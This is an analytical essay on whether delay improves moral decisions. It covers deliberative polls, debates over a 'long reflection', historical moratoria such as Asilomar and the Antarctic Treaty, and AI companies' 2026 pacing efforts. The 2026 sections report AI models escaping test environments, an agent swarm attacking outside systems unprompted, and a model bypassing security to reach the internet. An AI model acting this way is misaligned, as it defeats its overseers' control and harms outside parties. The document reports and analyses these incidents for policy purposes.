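The students in Basel paused for only three minutes, alone with the same few facts. During a ten-year moratorium, people can hear from those whom a decision would affect, try out a rule, see what goes wrong and vote out the politicians responsible. A new generation also begins to vote. We can therefore learn little about long public debates from the weak laboratory results, though they do count against the idea that time alone improves moral judgement.

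The experiments are a better guide to very short delays, such as the proposed five seconds before an autonomous weapon kills. Participants already had all the facts, and a little more time to consider them had no reliable effect. But an officer deciding whether to stop an attack usually lacks important facts, so a few extra seconds are most likely to help if the officer can use them to check another camera or call someone near the target.

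### Weekends of organised debate

Deliberative polls, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, resemble public debate more closely. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing papers. The participants discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts, and then answer the same survey again.

Opinions can change a lot in a few days. In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues gathered about 500 American voters in Texas for a long weekend called America in One Room. At the start, 79 per cent of the Republicans thought undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to live in the United States legally. By the end, 40 per cent did. About a year later, participants still voted differently from a control group, which the organisers attributed to greater political engagement. This is better evidence that participants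 stayed interested in politics than that they kept every opinion they had formed in Texas.

Ireland tried something similar on a plainly moral question. Between late 2016 and spring 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on the country's abortion law, and 64 per cent voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. In a May 2018 referendum, 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The similar figures suggest that the assembly was a good guide to what the public would accept, but they do not show that it caused the referendum result, because Irish opinion had been changing for decades.

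Whether the Irish assembly improved anyone's moral judgement depends on one's view of abortion. *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy* (Shapiro, 2017) notes a similar doubt about deliberative polls, whose participants may have changed their views without improving them. Some improvements are easier to recognise. If people correct a factual mistake, or can explain an opponent's position in terms the opponent accepts, they have learned something whichever side they end up on. Five weekends are long enough for this kind of learning, but participants may need longer to discover a mistake they all share.

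### Does competition keep thinking honest?

People bring to a citizens' assembly habits of reasoning they learned elsewhere. In the discussion under Christiano's essay on decoupling, Wei Dai asked whether such habits would survive if people no longer had to compete. He suggested that humanity may deliberate as well as it does only because of competition. On his account, our present standards of argument and evidence come from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because Europeans conquered other peoples, or because other peoples adopted them to avoid conquest or to become as rich as Europeans.

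Dai also suggested how the standards might decay. People hold opinions partly to show what sort of person they are, so ways of arguing may drift as fashions do. In the past, groups that happened to develop good habits of reasoning became more powerful and spread them. If competition ended, the drift would continue, but nothing would favour the better habits. New technology can also damage people's reasoning without anyone intending it, and Dai thought cable news and social media had recently done so.

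One critic, who compares the long reflection to a great stagnation, makes a similar argument about the whole economy. A tribe whose beliefs are foolish enough can no longer hunt, and a company that misunderstands its customers loses money. Academics depend much more on the opinions of other academics, so a bad idea can survive longer in a university. If economic growth also stopped, people could become richer only at one another's expense, and would use moral arguments to do so. The critic's example is Japan, which largely closed itself to foreigners for more than two centuries and, in his view, produced no great advance.

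The Japanese example is weak because the country's rulers wanted stability rather than moral discovery. They banned Christianity and censored books. Also, defenders of a long reflection do not propose to stop ordinary economic growth.

A more serious problem is that competition mainly punishes mistakes that make people lose. An army may be destroyed for being wrong about artillery, but a country could grow rich from slavery for centuries despite being wrong about it. Competition may still help moral thinking indirectly. Engineers and traders have to accept unwelcome evidence, and a society that respects them for it may be more willing to accept unwelcome moral arguments too.

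Christiano doubted there was much evidence for the permanent decline Dai feared. Many of the cases he could imagine involved insecure property or threats of violence, which a good settlement between rivals would remove. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, since nobody can see the far future, but he thought the current decline was severe. Several people close to him had become certain that the 2020 American presidential election was stolen, and he could not persuade them otherwise.

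Christiano expected easily avoided failures of deliberation to reduce the future's value by 10 per cent, and other failures to reduce it by another 10 per cent. He thought competition might halve the first loss, preserving about 5 per cent of the future's value, but would do little about most of the second. Dai estimated the total loss at more than 50 per cent.

Both men based these numbers on judgement rather than data, and they had no agreed way to measure the value of the future. The gap between their estimates reflects a disagreement about whether people will eventually abandon the bad ideas they have been talked into. Christiano's estimate implies that nearly everyone will, and Dai asked him what would make them do so.

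### Shapiro's case against seeking agreement

Shapiro defends competition within a democracy. He distinguishes deliberation, in which people look for agreement, from argument, in which each side tries to win. He prefers argument because opponents have a reason to expose each other's mistakes and because voters can hold the winner responsible for what it does.

A search for agreement can also reward stubbornness. If a jury has to be unanimous, an unreasonable juror with time to spare can wear down the others, who want to go home. The same thing happens in legislatures. In 2009, several centrist Republican senators showed interest in working with the Obama administration on emissions trading, but withdrew when Tea Party activists threatened to challenge them in their primaries. Shapiro thinks the British House of Lords deliberated best after 1911, once it had lost most of its power and had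 less to bargain over.

Governments may ignore a world assembly that can only give advice. But if the assembly has a veto over settling space, its members may bargain instead of deliberating. This makes a long reflection harder to organise.

But the competition Shapiro admires is very different from an arms race, because two parties compete under common rules, the winner governs for a limited time, and the loser can win the next election. An irreversible choice would deprive the loser of that second chance, so his argument also gives democracies a reason to leave such choices open. A treaty that postponed claims to other stars would still let parties argue about who should eventually own them.

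### When time makes things worse

A simple model with invented numbers shows why these disagreements matter. Suppose a society starts with an even chance of holding the right view on some moral question. In each decade, it has a chance *a* of correcting a wrong view and a chance *b* of losing a right one. After *t* decades, the chance that it holds the right view is *a*/(*a* + *b*) + (1/2 − *a*/(*a* + *b*)) × (1 − *a* − *b*)^*t*.

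| Chances per decade | Right after 10 years | Right after 50 years | Right after 100 years | Right in the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a wrong view 20%, loses a right one 5% | 58% | 73% | 78% | 80% |
| Corrects a wrong view 10%, loses a right one 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Corrects a wrong view 5%, loses a right one 20% | 43% | 27% | 22% | 20% |

More time helps only if people correct mistakes more often than they make new ones. When they do, most of the benefit comes early. In the top row, the first 50 years raise the chance by 23 points, and all later time adds only seven more. To get beyond 80 per cent, the society has to become better at thinking.

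### A shortage of competence

Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, argues that humanity's main problem is a lack of competence and not just a lack of time. He thinks the name "long reflection" wrongly suggests that people mostly need to think for longer. He lists eight flaws that he expects to be hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence:

1. People have no workable moral theory, because all the main ones have serious problems.
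2. They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy.
3. They do not realise how bad they are, and so act with too much confidence.
4. In practice, human morality is a kind of status game, and in most places it discourages careful thought.
5. People badly want power and status, which not everyone can have, but they rarely discuss this when planning for the future.
6. Flattery, hero worship and plausible arguments easily lead them astray.
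7. They do not understand what philosophy is, so they do not know how to get better at it.
8. They underestimate how many flaws they have and how these interact, so they put too much faith in partial solutions.

One of Dai's examples of overconfidence is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and whose founder said he wanted to do as much good as possible. A commenter replied that FTX looked more like fraud and bad incentives than a philosophical mistake. The commenter also defended the status game, arguing that the desire for status motivates a lot of useful work, and thought humanity's real weakness was large-scale coordination. Dai had left coordination off his list because he was focusing on the flaws that AI seemed least able to fix.

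Dai still wants a great deal of time. His main hope is that people have somehow made progress on these flaws over a very long period. He would preserve the conditions that made this progress possible and prevent anyone from gaining the power to derail it permanently.

Toby Ord replied in the comments that he agreed so strongly with Dai's concerns that he did not see the two proposals as alternatives. He saw the list as describing what would have to improve during a long reflection. He is optimistic because humanity has made so much moral progress in the past three thousand years, often when very few people were free to think about such things. He would like the process to continue for thousands of years, but would be cautious about organising it, because a formal structure might trap people in a bad view. He was not sure what it would clearly mean to say that humans are bad at philosophy,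 since we have no better philosophers to compare ourselves with.

They still disagree about the order. Ord wants humanity to become safe first and then reflect. Dai thinks humanity can be safe only once the correction is largely finished, because flawed people might adopt a terrible view early on, or stop too soon out of collective overconfidence. Ord admits that his sequence is a simplification, but he expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

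The past three thousand years are only limited reassurance, because nobody then had machines that could write a different persuasive message for every person on Earth. Ord avoids part of this danger by placing the long reflection before superintelligence. He believes MacAskill did too, although MacAskill's 2018 description included "vast intelligence". In Ord's version, people would build narrower and safer tools to help them think, and adopt more dangerous technologies only after working out how to keep the risk low.

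A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* interpreted the record of moral progress differently, arguing that technology had simply made good behaviour easier and more rewarding. The commenter's examples were that rich people no longer need slaves, and that public figures have to look virtuous because cameras follow them everywhere. The commenter thought the treatment of farm animals showed how little people had changed. If the commenter is right, centuries of discussion might achieve little without new inventions.

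But technology has also made bad behaviour more profitable. Slavery expanded across the American South after the cotton gin was invented in 1793. Campaigners in Britain were already trying to end the slave trade by then, and changes in technology cannot explain why they thought slavery was wrong. Their success took decades, and it depended on people using that time to testify, petition and argue, and on revolts by enslaved people.

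### What makes a delay useful

Extra time seems most useful when it lets people learn something they could not have worked out in advance. Another commenter gave the example of a teenager who feels certain she wants to be a doctor, trains for more than ten years and discovers in her first month that she hates the job. Spending a few weeks in a hospital first might have shown her this, even if thinking harder at school would not have.

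A ten-year delay before giving AI systems permanent political rights could be useful because researchers could look for better evidence of sentience, and different countries could try different protections and compare the results. The delay would be much less useful if the companies that sell AI labour controlled the research, because they would have a reason not to find that AI systems are being harmed. Similarly, the two years that experts have to draft rules for autonomous weapons will be more useful if armies share records of what their weapons actually hit.

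For distant galaxies, people would have almost no experience of this kind in advance. They would have to rely mainly on argument, where Dai's doubts about human competence are most serious. But a century's delay would lose so little that even a slight tendency to correct mistakes would justify it if the world stayed safe. A much longer delay would need better evidence that the tendency exists and will last.

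In all these cases, critics must be free to attack the leading view, and some of them should gain by proving it wrong. Scientists can build a career on disproving a famous theory, and an opposition party can win an election by exposing a bad policy. A period of reflection that rewarded only agreement would give critics no such incentive, even if nobody had to fight a war or run a business to survive.

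## Whether rivals can slow down together

Even a well-designed delay works only if rivals accept it. Models of a race can show when waiting is worthwhile, but not whether real competitors will wait. Scientists and governments have several times agreed to postpone activities they could have started immediately, and in 2026 the leading AI companies began to try something similar.

### Seven months without certain experiments

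By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with this recombinant DNA. One kind would have given antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, to bacteria that lacked them. The other would have put genes from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria that might escape and infect people.

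The rivals were laboratories competing for discoveries and prizes. They had reason to hurry, but they lost little by waiting, because most other research could continue and the leaders of the field had signed the letter themselves. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but only a few groups had mastered the technique, and most of them depended on public grants. Scientists also get no credit for secret discoveries, so anyone who cheated would have had to admit it to benefit. As far as anyone knows, nobody cheated.

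In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda so that the meeting could concentrate on laboratory accidents. The seven-month moratorium therefore led to better safety rules but very little moral deliberation.

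In the summer of 1976, after Harvard proposed a laboratory for the riskier recombinant DNA experiments, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted such work and asked a board of residents to study it. The residents questioned scientists on both sides for months, then recommended letting the research go ahead with extra safeguards. Like the scientists the year before, they dealt mainly with safety, but they showed that people with no training in biology could make good use of a short pause.

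Restraint became harder once there was more to win. In 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, and a team in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version.

### The gene-edited twins

In December 2015 scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit on editing human genes. Its organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique was safe enough and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. Unlike the scientists of 1974, they made moral agreement a condition for going ahead. But they did not say what would count as a consensus or who would declare it.

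The restraint held for almost three years. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered to try to make them resistant to HIV. He stood to gain fame and risked little legally, because Chinese regulations at the time forbade the procedure but set no serious penalty. Compliance depended on hospital ethics committees, and Chinese investigators found that he had forged his ethical approval. Several American scientists had known about his plans but gave no public warning.

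One person was enough to do something irreversible, since the twins may pass the changes on to their children. But the norm survived, and scientists around the world condemned the experiment. A court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made such procedures a crime. A third child was born from He's project in 2019, but nobody has confirmed any other case. Other researchers had nothing to gain by following him, because his head start gave him no power over them.

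Academies and ethics councils used the time gained to discuss the moral questions and publish long reports. Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded in 2018 that heritable editing could sometimes be acceptable if it served the future child's welfare and did not worsen social division. Others still reject it, though the discussion has clarified the disagreement. Commercial pressure is now growing, as American start-ups began raising money for embryo editing in 2025.

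### Antarctica and outer space

In 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The treaty left these disputes unsettled, but the signatories agreed that nothing a country did while the treaty was in force would strengthen or weaken its claim. This removed most of the reason to hurry, since a country could no longer improve its legal position by being the first to build a base.

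The Antarctic Treaty did not cover mining. In 1977 its members urged everyone not to mine while they negotiated, and in 1988 they agreed on rules that would have permitted it. Then Australia and France refused to ratify the rules, environmental campaigners pressed for a complete ban, and in 1991 governments signed one. From 2048, members can ask for a review, but they cannot lift the ban unless they agree on binding rules for mining.

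The Antarctic case is the best example here of a delay that let people change their minds. Governments spent most of that time working out how to mine Antarctica, then decided not to. If companies had started drilling in 1980, they would probably have fought the ban. But the temptation to mine was weak, because extracting anything from beneath the ice would have cost far more than extracting it elsewhere. Compliance is also unusually easy to check, because inspectors from any of the treaty's voting members may visit any station at any time. Even so, Russia's seabed surveys, which it describes as science, have raised suspicions that it is looking for oil.

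The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has lasted almost as long, but it shows that when governments postpone a question, a country that expects to profit can answer part of it alone. Governments banned claims to territory without agreeing on who may own materials taken from the Moon or an asteroid. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have required them to work out a system for sharing such resources, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2015, when mining had begun to look possible, the US Congress gave American companies the right to own what they extract. The US government says this does not amount to claiming territory.

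| Case | Temptation to go first | How others could check | How long it held | Moral deliberation in the time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Moderate: scientific credit | Publication, small community | 7 months, until rules replaced it | Little; mostly safety |
| Edited babies | Fame for one scientist, little lasting advantage | Ethics committees | Nearly 3 years before a breach; still the norm | A lot, without agreement |
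| Antarctic mining | Weak: high costs | Inspection at any time | Since 1977, first as voluntary restraint | Enough to reverse the original plan |
| Claims in space | Weak so far | Tracking of launches | Since 1967, with a dispute over mining | Little that governments accepted |

These cases are a favourable sample, because people agree to wait most readily when they lose little by waiting. The Biological Weapons Convention is a harder case. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The convention had no inspection system, and a weapon, unlike a scientific discovery, is useful to its owner even when kept secret. An AI model that a company uses only to improve its own research is also useful when kept secret.

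### July to September 2026

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed an early scheme in which each AI developer would test its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer and the others would all pause related work until adequate precautions were in place. By the summer of 2026, several companies had suffered serious incidents, but no such system existed.

In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei. The signers did not promise to slow down or ask anyone else to do so yet.

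Their reasoning came close to the infeasibility argument. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly because the statement would create common knowledge that companies might need ways to coordinate. Such common knowledge can matter even if nobody makes a promise. In the two-country example, each side waits only if it believes the other probably will, and this is easier to believe of a rival whose chief scientist has publicly asked for a way to slow down.

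OpenAI acted first, but only after accidents. It paused frontier training in the summer after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman raised the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

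On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Earlier in the year, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called the idea of substantially slowing AI untenable. What changed his mind, Amodei wrote, was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without instructions to do so. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

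1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that others can verify its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

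*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes three CEOs' responses over nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised to give evaluators employee-like access, the only specific commitment in the three responses. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces the reply in which he made that promise.

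### A lawsuit, a shelved model and an accord

Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they argued that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Antitrust law exists largely to stop companies from jointly holding back their products, because customers then pay more or get something worse. A joint slowdown can look much the same, even if its purpose is safety. Alaga and Schuett had warned that coordinated pausing might raise this problem.

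Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Until the legal position is clear, a company's lawyers have reason to prefer that it slow down alone, even though that would put it at the greatest competitive disadvantage.

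OpenAI did slow down alone, announcing in late September that it had stopped training its latest models, according to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). It stopped because an internal model had got around security measures and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) treats this as one of the clearest recent cases of a company holding back because it could not trust a model's behaviour. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

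On 29 September AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and concerns safety practices more than speed. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The United States also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. The hotline does not slow anyone down, but it would help the two governments if they later wanted to investigate a suspected breach.

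In October Anthropic gave six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR, and kept the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, combined proposals for Congress with steps Anthropic had already taken. The company had postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November until at least January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly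 half of it.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It began moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers, to safety and security work. These measures meant giving up something valuable to a competitor, so they are better evidence of willingness to slow down than essays are.

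Under its new speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Eli Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by two months. If the effect is proportional, a 14-day wait would delay it by only about 9 to 14 days.

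Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 days, but Anthropic waits only 14, much as the infeasibility argument predicts for a company facing competition. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that may grow longer. Anthropic's rivals have not adopted the rule, and Constantin notes that Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models only a day before the essay appeared.

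| Step in 2026 | Kind of step | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Request | Nobody |
| OpenAI's training pauses, July to September | Action | Nobody; OpenAI chose when to resume |
| Support from rival leaders, 12 September | Mostly words | Nobody |
| OpenAI's shelved model, September | Action | Nobody |
| White House accord, 29 September | Promise | Nobody in law |
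| Outside evaluators, October and November | Action | The companies set the terms |
| Anthropic's delays, November | Action | Nobody; Anthropic can end them |
| Federal and Californian bills | Proposal | Governments, if the bills pass |

### What a law would have to measure

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that hardly any supporters of pacing can say how it would work. He distinguishes three methods, which he would use in sequence. Input limits reduce the resources that go into improving AI, such as computing power. Safety gates require a company to meet a standard before it continues. Speed limits cap the amount of progress in a given period.

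Input limits are popular because computing power is easy to count, but Leicht thinks companies could game them, for example by labeling an experiment as safety work when it also makes the next model more capable. A speed limit avoids this problem but requires an accepted way to measure progress, and METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic suggests that nobody has one yet. Safety gates need an agreed test for whether a model is safe. Each method leaves something for rivals to agree on, so nobody could yet enforce an instruction to slow down, though this is not a reason to give up.

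Amodei's legislative plan relies mainly on gates. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) summarises its five principles. Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models and could block training runs as well as releases. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do in banks. A legal speed limit would restrict how companies use new models to improve their successors. Finally, a qualified agency would hold back any model that reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards.

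Amodei also considered capping computing power for research but now prefers these capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh observes that the power to block training, combined with the thresholds, comes close to requiring a licence to train. That goes well beyond anything the companies have accepted so far. OpenAI's essay of the same day also calls for shared standards, but Parekh finds no enforcer or waiting period in it.

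### The bills

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills on AI by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. By early December, the newsletter Transformer counted three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, while Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

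Only the third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government directly limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. If AI companies double the pace of their research again in that time, the regulator will begin work under very different conditions.

Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) points out that any bill will have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house.

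States may move first. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, and Josh Becker, a state senator, have introduced a bill with "speed limits". In *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, Becker presents the bill as the first of its kind. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. California already requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but those duties do not limit how fast a company may develop AI.

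A law could solve the problem that voluntary steps cannot. If it made every American company wait 60 days, none would lose its place by waiting, and a court could not treat compliance as a conspiracy. The law would not cover companies abroad.

### Time for what?

Nearly everyone involved wants the extra time for safety. The employees' statement mentions new risks, security measures and oversight. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says there are many reasons to pace AI but concentrates on existential risk. Amodei's case for pacing is mainly about alignment research. He mentions public deliberation in only one sentence, saying that society must have a say in how people use the technology.

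His actions follow the same order. Anthropic used its delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. None of the five principles creates a citizens' assembly, funds research on the moral status of AI systems, or requires a company to wait until a legislature has debated a question. Like the scientists at Asilomar, the companies concentrated on accidents and left the ethics for later.

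There are good reasons for that order. An AI system that escapes control could destroy everything, including the chance to deliberate. Engineers can also start fixing a security flaw right away, while nobody can plan when people will agree about digital minds. Some signatories did have wider aims. Edward Hughes, a chief scientist at the company Inherent, wrote that pacing would give people time to understand society-wide changes. Leicht also wants to slow AI so that institutions can keep up, and he notes that it is hard to legislate when a new generation of models arrives before a bill can pass.

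But a pause for safety work does not automatically give people time for moral deliberation. Ireland's citizens' assembly spent several months on abortion, a subject its members had known about all their lives. Six weeks would be too short for a similar assembly on the rights of AI systems, even if someone had organised one. A safety gate also opens once engineers have met a safety standard, whether or not the public has settled any moral question. A government that wanted to use the pause for deliberation would have to fund that deliberation separately and start it before the pause.

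### Who sets the pace

The sharpest criticism of Amodei's first essay came from Dave Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objects that an industry in a race should not write its own rules. He thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning at the time, and expects the company to revise them whenever they get in its way. He would rather existing agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforced the law more aggressively.

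Karpf is especially doubtful about the embedded evaluators. Bank examiners have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines, whereas an evaluator invited by a company can lose access. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what the Anthropic employees they work alongside earn for similar work, many would eventually apply for jobs there. He draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

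METR's first report partly supports both sides, because Anthropic did not control the estimates but did redact much of the evidence. Amodei's second essay partly addresses Karpf's objection, since he now calls for legal requirements, wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply, and would give the government power to stop Anthropic's own training. Such rules could still favour the company that helped design them, because it already has the staff and procedures that smaller competitors would have to build.

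Karpf (2026) notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead in November. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Even that decision may have had mixed motives. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power at the time that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve waiting customers.

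The leading AI companies also face suspicion in China. Luo (2026), in the Beijing News commentary *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, accepts that the accidents were real and the warnings sincere, but points out that the companies calling for a slowdown are the ones moving fastest. Luo concludes that warnings about risk have to lead to rules that treat everyone alike. A slowdown that freezes the present ranking appeals to whoever is ahead, and a country in second place will judge the proposal with that in mind.

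David Sacks, a former Trump official, was suspicious for a different reason. Berkowitz reports that Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, saying their appeals were otherwise a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Both companies have since partly met his challenge by delaying some training, but Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they have done too little. Anthropic hopes to pull its rivals towards better safety by being the most successful company, and Mowshowitz replies that this encourages them to race towards superintelligence as well. He adds that, by Amodei's account, a company can still set a good example from second place.

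Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. Amodei accepts that this limits his plan. He wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead. Leicht thinks the lead is large enough that Congress or the president could soon restrain American companies without a Chinese agreement. Both could be right, since a lead can be large enough for one delay but not for an indefinite series of them.

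### Testing the claim that rivals will not wait

Competitors have sometimes waited for one another. Biologists in many countries stopped the same experiments for seven months, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept their promise about Antarctica through three decades of Cold War. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is pessimistic about restraint overall, but argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments have often gone to comparable lengths when they had the will.

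Rivals have kept to mutual restraint where going first brought little lasting advantage or where cheating would have been exposed. Restraint failed with Soviet biological weapons, where a cheat could gain a military advantage in secret. The most capable AI systems resemble those weapons more than they resemble Antarctic minerals, because they are very valuable and their owners can use them for months without showing them to anyone. Training frontier systems still requires huge data centres, which are easier to find than a germ laboratory, but outsiders can't easily tell what the chips are computing.

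The events of 2026 are weaker evidence that rivals can slow down together than the headlines suggested. OpenAI paused after its own accidents, Anthropic chose its own delay, and both pauses lasted weeks. Neither company made its pause depend on what the other did, and no government has agreed with another to limit the speed of AI. The pauses do show that a leading company will sometimes give up part of its lead without any guarantee in return, which a simple model of the race would not predict.

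The record is more encouraging about postponing particular moral choices. Permanent claims to other star systems resemble claims to Antarctica in the 1950s, because few countries could make them and they would bring little immediate profit. Other countries could also see the launches. Governments could copy the Antarctic Treaty clause that stopped new bases from strengthening old claims. A rule against giving AI systems permanent political rights would be even easier to check, because elections are public. But if the first to break a rule gains something of lasting value, people cannot count on recovering from the breach as they did in 2018.

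Amodei must next decide in January whether to extend Anthropic's own delay. He has said he will if the company's safety work is not good enough by then, and he will be making that decision while watching what his competitors have built in the meantime.
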